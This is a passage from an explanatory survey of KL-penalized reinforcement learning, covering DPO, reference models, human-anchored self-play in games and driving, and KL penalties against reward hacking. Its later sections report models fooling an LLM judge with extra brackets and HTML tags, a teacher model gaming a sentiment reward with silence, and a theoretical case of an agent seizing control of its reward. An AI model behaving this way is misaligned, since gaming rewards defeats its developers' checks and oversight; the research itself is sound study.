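*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution using Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The reference is the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), the factor exp[r(y)/β] is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior (the revised probabilities). In the three-answer example, the prior odds are 70 to 1 in favor of the first answer over the third. With β = 1, the evidence factor is 20 times larger for the third answer than for the first, so the revised odds are 3.5 to 1 in favor of the first.

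This interpretation gives a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on flaws in the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is wrong for a language model, which should produce a variety of good texts. They acknowledge that tasks such as translation may call for only the best answer, but reply that a full distribution over answers can also show how uncertain the model is.

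They also use the interpretation to separate two kinds of failure. The posterior may be the wrong target because the reward or the reference is poor, or training may fail to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues had measured the second kind by estimating the best policy, which they did by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by their rewards. After the usual 2 million training samples, the learner got clearly less reward than the best policy at the same distance from the reference, and longer training closed most of the gap.

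Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximizing reward without the KL term damages language models, while methods that reduce a different divergence instead of maximizing a reward produce results comparable to the penalty's. This supports attributing much of the benefit to the reference model, but it doesn't change what training aims for, since both descriptions have the same optimum.

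The analogy is also loose because the developer sets the strength of the evidence through β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine it. Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 is like counting the same evidence four times. Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings. Even under the Bayesian interpretation, the model still collapses onto one answer when β is small, as the last row of the three-answer table shows.

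### Direct preference optimization keeps the reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives DPO from the solution above, so DPO includes a KL penalty even though it may not seem to.

The derivation uses the equation that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy, r(y) = β · ln[π\*(y)/ref(y)] + β · ln Z. The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the second answer rose from 0.29 to 0.47 and the first fell from 0.70 to 0.41. The difference ln(0.47/0.29) − ln(0.41/0.70) is about 1, which is the difference between their rewards. So the probabilities of the trained model and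 the reference are enough to recover how much better one answer is than another.

DPO assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a probability. Replacing the rewards with the learner's own log-ratios gives the loss for one comparison:

−ln σ(β · ln[π(w)/ref(w)] − β · ln[π(l)/ref(l)]).

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the reference, and the other answer less so. The reference affects when the learner stops. Suppose people prefer one answer over another, but the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.70. By the time the learner gives the two equal probability, it has moved a long way from the reference, and with β = 1 the pull from this comparison is only about 3% as strong as at the start. The learner may therefore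 keep favoring the worse answer for a long time. With β = 0.1, 79% of the original pull remains at that point, and the problem mostly disappears.

### Choosing the reference

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) point out that researchers have paid much more attention to the form of the penalty than to which model serves as the reference. They focus on references made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation saves computation, but the small model tends to keep the larger model's common behaviors and lose its rare ones.

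A loss of this kind can be hard to notice. In one experiment, the true distribution had eight clusters of data points. A model that covered six of them and a distilled version that covered four produced samples of nearly identical quality. A developer who only inspected samples would have seen no reason to prefer the first model.

In the three-answer example, if distillation reduces the reference probability of the third answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 and gives the difference to the first answer, the best policy with β = 1 gives the third answer about 0.1% of the time instead of 12%. The learner will also rarely write that answer during training, so it has few chances to learn that the answer earns a reward. Cha and Cho call these effects together the "low-recall trap".

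They recommend training the larger model on preferences first and distilling it afterward. In experiments with the clusters and with SmolLM2, a family of small language models, this order led to higher rewards and less variation between runs. The cluster experiment supports their explanation more clearly because the researchers could directly control which behaviors the reference had lost. With language models, a reference that covers more behaviors is often also more capable in other ways.

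### When the reference is overconfident outside its data

A reference can also be too certain in situations that its training data didn't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). Their reference policies learned from expert demonstrations to predict a movement as a bell curve, with a mean (the most likely movement) and a variance (how much the movement might reasonably differ from the mean).

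A reference model should have a large variance in unfamiliar situations, where it has little data. The researchers found that in commonly used neural networks, the variance was instead small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

This matters because the KL divergence between two bell curves includes the term

(learner's mean − reference's mean)² / (2 · reference's variance).

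Suppose the means differ by 0.5. If the reference's standard deviation is 0.5, the term equals 0.5 nats. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the term equals 50 nats. The learner is then penalized most for departing from the reference in places where the reference's predictions are mostly guesses. The training signal also grows as the standard deviation shrinks, and in some of the researchers' tests it became too large for the computer to represent.

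They isolated the effect in a task where a simulated hand had to unlatch and open a door. All the references had the same means and differed only in their variances. The means alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time, so the penalty made them worse than the reference. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, the trained policies succeeded almost 100% of the time.

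The neural-network references already had a minimum variance, which kept the penalty finite but did not stop the learner from being drawn toward poor movements in unfamiliar situations. Averaging several networks didn't either. The Gaussian process made each round of training take between 1.2 and 3.9 times as long in the researchers' measurements.

A learner can exploit the mistakes a frozen partner makes outside its data. An overconfident reference causes a different problem, because the penalty holds the learner to the reference's bad choices. Rudner and colleagues' results come from continuous movements and small sets of demonstrations (25 for the door task). A language model's reference has learned from far more data and chooses among separate words, so the squared distance in the formula above has no direct counterpart. The reference can still give a sensible word a very low probability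 in an unfamiliar context, which makes the penalty for using that word high.

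## Can self-play stay close to human play and still become strong?

Self-play has stayed close to human play and still become strong in several games and in simulated driving. Agents that plan or learn with a penalty for departing from human play have become much stronger than policies that only imitate people, and they often predict human behavior about as well. The best evidence from games with people comes from Diplomacy, where two such agents finished first and third in a tournament. The amount of human data needed varies greatly between tasks. In two-player contests, self-play can become very strong without a human anchor.

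### Combining imitation with search

Human-regularized methods begin with an imitation policy that researchers train on recorded human games and then freeze. A search procedure or a self-play learner then looks for the policy that maximizes

expected value − λ · KL(learner to imitation policy).

This is the same penalty developers use for language models, with λ in place of β. Search adds the planning that imitation lacks by simulating what might follow each move and estimating how good the result would be.

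Suppose human players in a Diplomacy position choose order A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and search estimates that these orders will earn 20%, 25% and 30% of the game's points.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22.5% |
| λ = 1 | 58% | 31% | 11% | 22.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 23.8% |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% | 29.9% |

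The agent plays almost exactly as people do when λ is large, but when λ is small it nearly always chooses the order with the highest estimated value, even if people rarely choose that order.

The penalty also limits how far the best policy can move from the imitation policy. Copying the imitation policy has no penalty, so a different policy is worthwhile only if it gains at least as much value as it loses to the penalty. If no policy can gain more than D, the best policy's KL divergence from the imitation policy can't exceed D/λ. This limit is loose (10 nats when D = 1 and λ = 0.1), but it doesn't depend on what the other players do.

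### Predicting and beating people at chess and Go

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to chess and Go using Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used in programs such as AlphaZero. At each simulated position, the search tries the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus grows with the imitation policy's probability for the move and shrinks as the search revisits it. This procedure approximately solves a KL-penalized problem, and the size of the bonus plays the role of λ.

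For chess, the researchers used Maia, a set of networks that each learned from roughly 10 million games to imitate online players at a particular rating. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They then measured how often each policy's most probable move matched the move a person had played.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search with the best anchor strength | Search with the weakest anchor |
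|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains in prediction were small, though well beyond the statistical error of about 0.1 points, and the gains in playing strength were much larger. Most of the anchor strengths Jacob and colleagues tried improved both, and some of the resulting agents won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy. An imitation policy plays worse than the people it copies partly because it doesn't plan, so a little planning makes it both stronger and more like them.

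Search helped most in predicting highly rated players, perhaps because they plan more deeply. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer version of Maia. Carlson froze the imitation policy, had a chess engine evaluate its 16 most probable moves, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. Gains were very small for players rated 2500 to 2800, but most of their positions had no engine analysis, so search could still help at that level.

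Jacob and colleagues didn't test their chess and Go agents against people. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports such a test with Allie, a program that learned only from human games and searches longer in positions where people would think longer. Against online players rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's skill differed from its opponent's by an average of 49 Elo points. A player with that advantage would be expected to score about 57%. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie played at grandmaster strength.

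### Why one λ was not enough in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy all seven players move at once, so the value of an order depends on what everyone else does. Jacob and colleagues' agent samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy and uses a second network to estimate the outcomes. It then repeatedly adjusts each player's policy in response to the others. The penalty applies to all seven players, so λ affects the agent's predictions of the other players as well as its own choices.

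With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. A mild penalty probably raised the score because it helped the agent predict its human-like opponents. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

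A single λ is still a compromise, because the value that best describes other players may be too high for strong play. People also differ, and the same person may plan carefully on one turn and follow habit on the next. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) therefore drew a new λ for each player at every step of the search. During games, they usually chose λ with equal probability from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

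In the example with three orders, averaging over these four values gives A a probability of 11%, B 10% and C 79%. With λ = 0.01 alone, the agent would nearly rule out A, the order people choose most often, while with λ = 0.1 alone, it would expect the best order only 20% of the time. The mixture lets the agent prepare for both a strong player and one who follows habit.

After making these predictions, the agent chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It could play more strongly than it expected others to because they didn't know which kind of player it was. On the first turn it used λ = 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more humanlike.

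### A Diplomacy tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues also used this search within self-play training, keeping the same imitation policy as the anchor throughout. Through self-play, the agent learned how much a position is worth when the players are competent and human-like. An imitation policy makes more blunders than people do, so values based on it mislead in positions that require accurate play.

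The researchers tested two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The players knew that one of them was an AI but not which one. The tournament also included DORA and an agent trained as a best response to the imitation policy, with no penalty of its own.

| Agent | Average score in 50 games | Rank among 43 participants with at least five games |
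|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained with higher λ | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, trained with lower λ | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3%. The scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly better than the best response. The gap was wider in tests with a varied group of bots, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and the best response scored 18%. Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each chose a version as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

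In the tests with bots, an agent that started self-play from the imitation policy but had no penalty for moving away from it scored only 15%. Its predictions of human orders also got worse as training continued, while Diplodocus's predictions stayed accurate.

### Two experiments in Hanabi

Hanabi is a harder test of compatibility because the players share a single score and have to understand each other's hints. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained an imitation policy on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. They then built their agent in three steps:

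1. They ran search anchored to the imitation policy, with λ values centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10, to generate 250,000 games by simulated players of different strengths. They trained a new model of human play on these games.
2. They trained a learner to play well with this model, with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) for leaving the original imitation policy.
3. In games with people, the agent also searched before each move to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A strong penalty (λ = 2) kept it close to what it had learned in the second step.

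The comparison agent was a best response to the original imitation policy, with no penalty. It averaged 23.2 points with that policy, which scored 19.7 with a copy of itself. The researchers suspected that the agent had learned to exploit flaws in its frozen partner.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with an expert human, one with the best response and one with the anchored agent. They didn't know which partner was which. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

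| People tested | With a human expert | With the best response | With the anchored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents had higher averages than the human experts, but the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points. The difference between the agents was not significant. The anchored agent did better with experts and slightly worse with beginners and intermediate players. (The two remaining people were newcomers.)

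In the second experiment, all the human players were experts, who alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The anchored agent averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, and the best response averaged 21.2 over 111. Teams got a perfect score in 32% of games with the anchored agent and 23% with the best response. Neither difference reached the usual standard for significance (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Together the experiments suggest, but don't establish, that anchoring improves on a best response when the partners are experts. They don't show which of the three steps helped, because Hu and colleagues tested only the complete method.

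### Human-like driving at a small size

Driving combines individual goals with shared conventions, and simulated cars trained by self-play alone may speed, cut in or squeeze through narrow gaps.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used a large model of human driving to score the self-play of a much smaller policy. The large model had 3.2 million parameters and was trained on recorded traffic, while the small policy had about 65,000 parameters. At each step, the small policy received a reward equal to a weighted log-probability of its action under the large model, and a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from that model's distribution. The large model had access to the entire scene, but each simulated driver saw only its surroundings.

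The researchers measured realism by comparing simulated speeds, distances between vehicles and positions on the road with recorded human driving.

| Policy | Realism (0 to 1) | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Scenarios per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 212 |
| Self-play with a small imitation policy as anchor | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% | 212 |
| Self-play with the large model as anchor | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 212 |
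| The large model itself | 0.766 | 6% | 9% | 22.5 |

Anchoring self-play to the large model closed a little over half the gap in realism between them, but made no clear difference to collisions. The tenfold speed advantage comes from the policy's small size, since self-play without an anchor is just as fast. The anchor makes the policy's behavior more human-like at the same speed, which is useful for simulating traffic to test self-driving software.

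The anchor roughly halved training speed because the large model took up memory that could have held more simulations. Each run took 24 to 48 hours. In separate tests of the two signals, the KL penalty accounted for most of the gain. The log-probability reward alone pushed the policy toward the most common actions and made its behavior less varied.

The reference didn't have to be very good. When Chang and colleagues used a model with only 0.3 million parameters and a realism score of 0.64, the trained policy still reached 0.73. The policy had to avoid crashes and react to other cars, so it could keep the reference's general style while correcting some of its mistakes.

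Realism scores can penalize safe driving that differs from the recording, which affects all these comparisons. In one scene, the simulated car lost points for continuing safely along the road when the recorded driver turned into a parking lot. Some recordings also contain errors that make a car appear to hit something, and policies score higher for copying these errors.

### How much human driving is enough?

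Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained imitation policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving and used each as a frozen anchor. Their self-play agents gathered about 63 years of simulated experience. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. Training also used a forward KL penalty, from the anchor to the learner.

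In the main test, the agent drove among cars that followed recorded human paths.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
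| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the agent with thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The agent also drove more patiently, taking 64 steps per trip on average instead of 38, and its realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. However, it left the road more often, so its overall success rate barely changed.

The imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of data succeeded in only 37% of trips, while the agent anchored to it succeeded in 97%. A policy that drives poorly can therefore be a useful anchor if the reward corrects its mistakes. More data didn't raise the realism score, and imitation with 52 days of data still scored higher, at 0.755.

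The 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the anchor imitated. The simulations also took their roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. The other cars in the test couldn't react, so some collisions were unavoidable. Nobody has shown that the agent would drive well among real people. In 200 especially difficult scenes, its at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

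Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents against the recorded cars, which acted as frozen partners. These agents had fewer at-fault collisions with recorded cars (0.2% to 0.3%) but more collisions with copies of themselves (0.8% to 1.2%) than anchored self-play agents. Recorded cars always follow the same paths, so an agent can learn to avoid them without learning to drive among cars that respond to it.

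### Self-play between language models

Developers can also improve a language model by having it compete with itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate preference model estimates which answers people would prefer, and training makes those answers more likely. The aim is a model whose answers would be preferred over any competitor's at least half the time.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Each player tries to maximize its chance of winning minus its own penalty. After three rounds of training, the penalty raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answer quality, from 28.5% to 35.4%. It also raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 38.8% to 43.7% and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 50.5% to 51.8%. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

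The Mistral model trained without the penalty began to worsen after the third round. The version with the penalty scored slightly lower after one round, 23.2% against 24.8%, but much higher by the third. Its answers were also more varied. The best penalty for Mistral combined forward and reverse KL.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference helps by making up for mistakes in the preference model, which had only 0.4 billion parameters. They report a gain of just 0.44 points with a much larger preference model, which fits that explanation. This benefit differs from the one in Diplomacy and Hanabi, where the anchor helped agents coordinate with people. The language models didn't need to share a convention with a partner, and no people took part in these tests.

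### When does anchoring bring both strength and compatibility?

Hu and colleagues name the need for large amounts of human data as the main limitation of their method. The driving results show that not every task needs so much. Thirty minutes of driving contains about 18,000 steps, far less data than 240,000 games of Hanabi. One likely reason is that a sensible reward and the layout of the road already rule out most bad driving, so the anchor only has to supply a normal pace and manner. Hanabi's rules leave the meaning of a hint open, so an agent may need many examples to learn what people mean by it in different situations.

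Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested this problem directly in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They used more than 147,000 Hanabi games to train stand-ins for human players, first by imitation and then by anchored self-play. They released only 3,079 games to other researchers, who have to build agents that play well with the stand-ins. The methods that Dizdarević and colleagues tried had considerable difficulty. Human conventions can also come from sources other than game records. The anchored Hanabi agent by Chirra and colleagues got them from a program that a language model wrote from a written description.

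Any anchor passes on the habits of particular people. The games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected all come from one online community with its own conventions. Hu and colleagues' data came from a different site, where few experts play, which may be why experts scored higher with each other than with the agent. In the driving study, all the demonstrations came from expert drivers of Waymo's vehicles, who may be more careful than most drivers. The reward can correct habits that lower the score, but habits that don't affect the score remain, even if the agent will work with people who have different ones.

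With enough memory and computing power, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and it has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go without human data. In such games, a human anchor can weaken play. Jacob and colleagues prove that their search reaches an approximate equilibrium whose possible error grows in proportion to λ. An anchored chess program is useful for practice or teaching, but for maximum strength λ should eventually go to zero.

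The number of players matters less than whether they need to cooperate. Self-play has also worked well in six-player poker, which, unlike Diplomacy, is almost entirely adversarial. Human data can still help a learner find good strategies in a two-player game, as it did for AlphaStar.

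## Does staying close to the reference stop reward hacking?

Staying close to the reference reduces reward hacking but doesn't reliably stop it. In one experiment, a model trained with a KL penalty got better at mathematics, while one trained without it learned mainly to fool its judge. In others, the penalty worked no better than ending training early, only delayed a decline, or held back a model whose reward was sound. There are also theoretical reasons to think that a very capable learner could exploit a faulty reward while staying close to its reference.

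### Why closeness should help

A proxy reward is usually most accurate on the kind of behavior its designers used to build it. For example, a reward model is typically trained on people's choices between responses that the initial model wrote, so its scores are less reliable when the learner writes very different ones. A KL penalty keeps the learner mostly to responses that the reward model can score accurately, as Ziegler and colleagues intended.

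However, the penalty does not correct the reward's mistakes. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that when the reference gives two outputs the same probability, only the proxy reward affects which one the policy favors. If the proxy rates the worse of two such outputs 0.5 points higher and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the best penalized policy produces the worse output about 148 times (e⁵) as often as the better one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and recommends correcting the reward.

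### How quality changes with distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout training. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to maximize a proxy's score and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

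The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy model. To take made-up values, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score is 1.4 at 4 nats, peaks at 1.8 at about 20 nats, and falls to 0.8 by 100 nats. Larger proxy models and more training data led to better gold scores. Using a larger learner hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

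The curve supports the case for staying close to the reference, since the gold score rises at first and falls only after the learner has moved too far away. But when Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the learner had moved. A penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one and stopped sooner, so ending the unpenalized run early would have worked just as well. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score.

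Stopping at the right point is still valuable. In the example above, a run that continues to 100 nats loses more than half of its peak score. But the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so developers need another measure of quality to choose β or decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

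### Learners that fool a reward model or a judge

A more recent study found a clearer benefit from the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, rather than people, chose between pairs of responses to provide training data for the reward model, and later compared each trained model's responses with a fixed set of answers.

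| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that a model won. Gradient regularization, the researchers' own method, favors policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when their parameters change slightly.

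The researchers used early stopping in all of these runs, so the penalty improved on early stopping alone here. This may differ from the 2022 result because Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping already slows the learner's movement. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so clipping had no effect. They also tuned the penalty's strength for each model.

They then tested a reward that was easier to exploit. Models solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judged the solutions. The judge saw the correct answer and rated each solution's correctness from 1 to 5. For comparison, other runs used a simple rule to check the final answer. Both kinds of run also gave points for following the required format.

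| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The figures show true accuracy on test problems. With the judge and no regularization, the 1.5B model lost nearly all its accuracy. The researchers found that models learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and new HTML tags. With the KL penalty, the 1.5B model finished 18 points above its starting accuracy. This is strong evidence that a penalty can limit the damage from a bad reward. The model still ended well below the 72.9% it reached with the rule and no penalty, however. For the 0.5B model, the penalty's benefit was no larger than the variation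 between runs.

With the rule, the penalty had much less to prevent, and it lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by 8 points. That model started at 3%, so it had to change a great deal to succeed. The 1.5B model started at 37.5% and lost only half a point.

The comparison may understate how well a penalty can work in mathematics. The researchers took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularization either, but they tried two learning rates with it. Each 1.5B result comes from a single run, while the 0.5B results average three.

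A better judge can also reduce reward hacking. The 0.5B model reached about the same accuracy with a stronger 4B judge and no regularization as it did with the weaker judge and gradient regularization. Training took 88 minutes with the stronger judge and 84 with the weaker one.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization is based on the idea that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy reward. For example, adding a few brackets to a wrong answer might raise its proxy reward from 1 to 5 without changing its meaning. The true reward should change more gradually, so a sharp peak is probably an error in the proxy.

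The gradient is the list of slopes of the average reward with respect to each of the model's parameters. The slopes are steep on the way up a narrow peak and gentler on the way up a broad one. The method therefore maximizes

reward − γ · (squared length of the gradient),

where γ sets the strength of the regularization. No reference model appears in this objective, so the learner can move as far as it likes.

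Each update has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient from a batch of responses.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance along the gradient, as a test.
3. Calculate the gradient again at the new point, using the same responses.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them, using the change in the gradient to steer away from places where it grows quickly.

In one experiment, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the added time was small. In the unregularized run with the judge, the gradient grew as the model's true accuracy collapsed, which fits the explanation.

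Ackermann and colleagues note that their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between similar responses. Similarity is hard to define for text, and in mathematics a single changed digit can make an answer wrong. They add that the method could favor a broad peak that is itself an error, which might cause reward hacking. They saw no such case, but they recommend monitoring separately for kinds of hacking that their theory doesn't cover.

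They also report a subtler problem with a rule-based reward. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a model trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest questions, but its accuracy on the hardest fell slightly, from 15.2% after 250 updates to 14.3% after 1,000. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They call the focus on easy questions a form of reward hacking. They didn't test a KL penalty in this experiment.

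### Small divergence, large change in behavior

A penalty that works on today's models may not restrain a much more capable learner. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider an agent that could get nearly the maximum reward by seizing control of the reward itself. Its reference is a policy that imitates trusted people, who would never do this. The researchers argue that a KL penalty toward the imitator may still allow it:

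1. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good imitator can't rule out every action that the people would never take, so it must give some of those actions a meaningful probability.
2. A good imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, because simple explanations deserve more belief before the evidence comes in.
3. A policy that gets nearly the maximum reward can be simple to describe, even if it is hard to carry out. "Do whatever maximizes this number" is a short description.
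4. A learner that seeks reward can select this behavior and follow it consistently, at a small cost in KL divergence.

The proof compares two hypotheses about the people being imitated. The first is that they will continue to act as they always have, and the second is that they will do so only until some new event occurs, then maximize the reward. Both make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can raise the probability of the first relative to the second. The imitator can assign the first a higher probability only because it is simpler, since each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its initial probability. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it is about a millionth as probable as the first. A learner that acts on the second hypothesis after the event has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about ln(2²⁰), or 14 nats,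 however long it continues.

More data about the people doesn't solve this. It leaves fewer simple events that are still new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe limit on KL divergence grows extremely slowly as a result.

The underlying problem is that a learner can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator and the learner each take it 1% of the time. The learner's KL divergence is then zero from the imitator but infinite from the people.

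The theorem needs strong assumptions. The imitator must consider every hypothesis a computer program could express, which no real system can do. A simple new event must occur, and the limit on KL divergence must cover the agent's whole lifetime. Even then, the theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the limit. A real learner would still have to find that policy, which is dangerous only if very high reward requires dangerous behavior.

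Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the researchers trained a policy based on another copy to play the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate model judged the student's replies to be positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

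The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then replied with nothing too. The sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it in the first few turns to establish this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

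GPT-3.5 picked the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 89% of transcript comparisons and over the 10-nat teacher in 85%. It picked the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82%, so the tighter limit did reduce the damage. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose, even though the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore recommend looking at total divergence rather than the average per token.

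This was a mild failure with a crude reward, and the experiment doesn't test the third step of the argument. Silence was simple, but not because it maximized the reward. The experiment does show how a learner can make a simple behavior normal even when its reference rarely starts it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, is worse than limiting KL divergence, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible. They don't conclude that developers should replace KL divergence with another measure of distance.

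### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the reference. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help.

Suppose one hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to the person sending an email and 0.5 to the person waiting, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator sends the email with probability 0.2, waits with probability 0.5, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If any plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to an action, the imitator never takes it.

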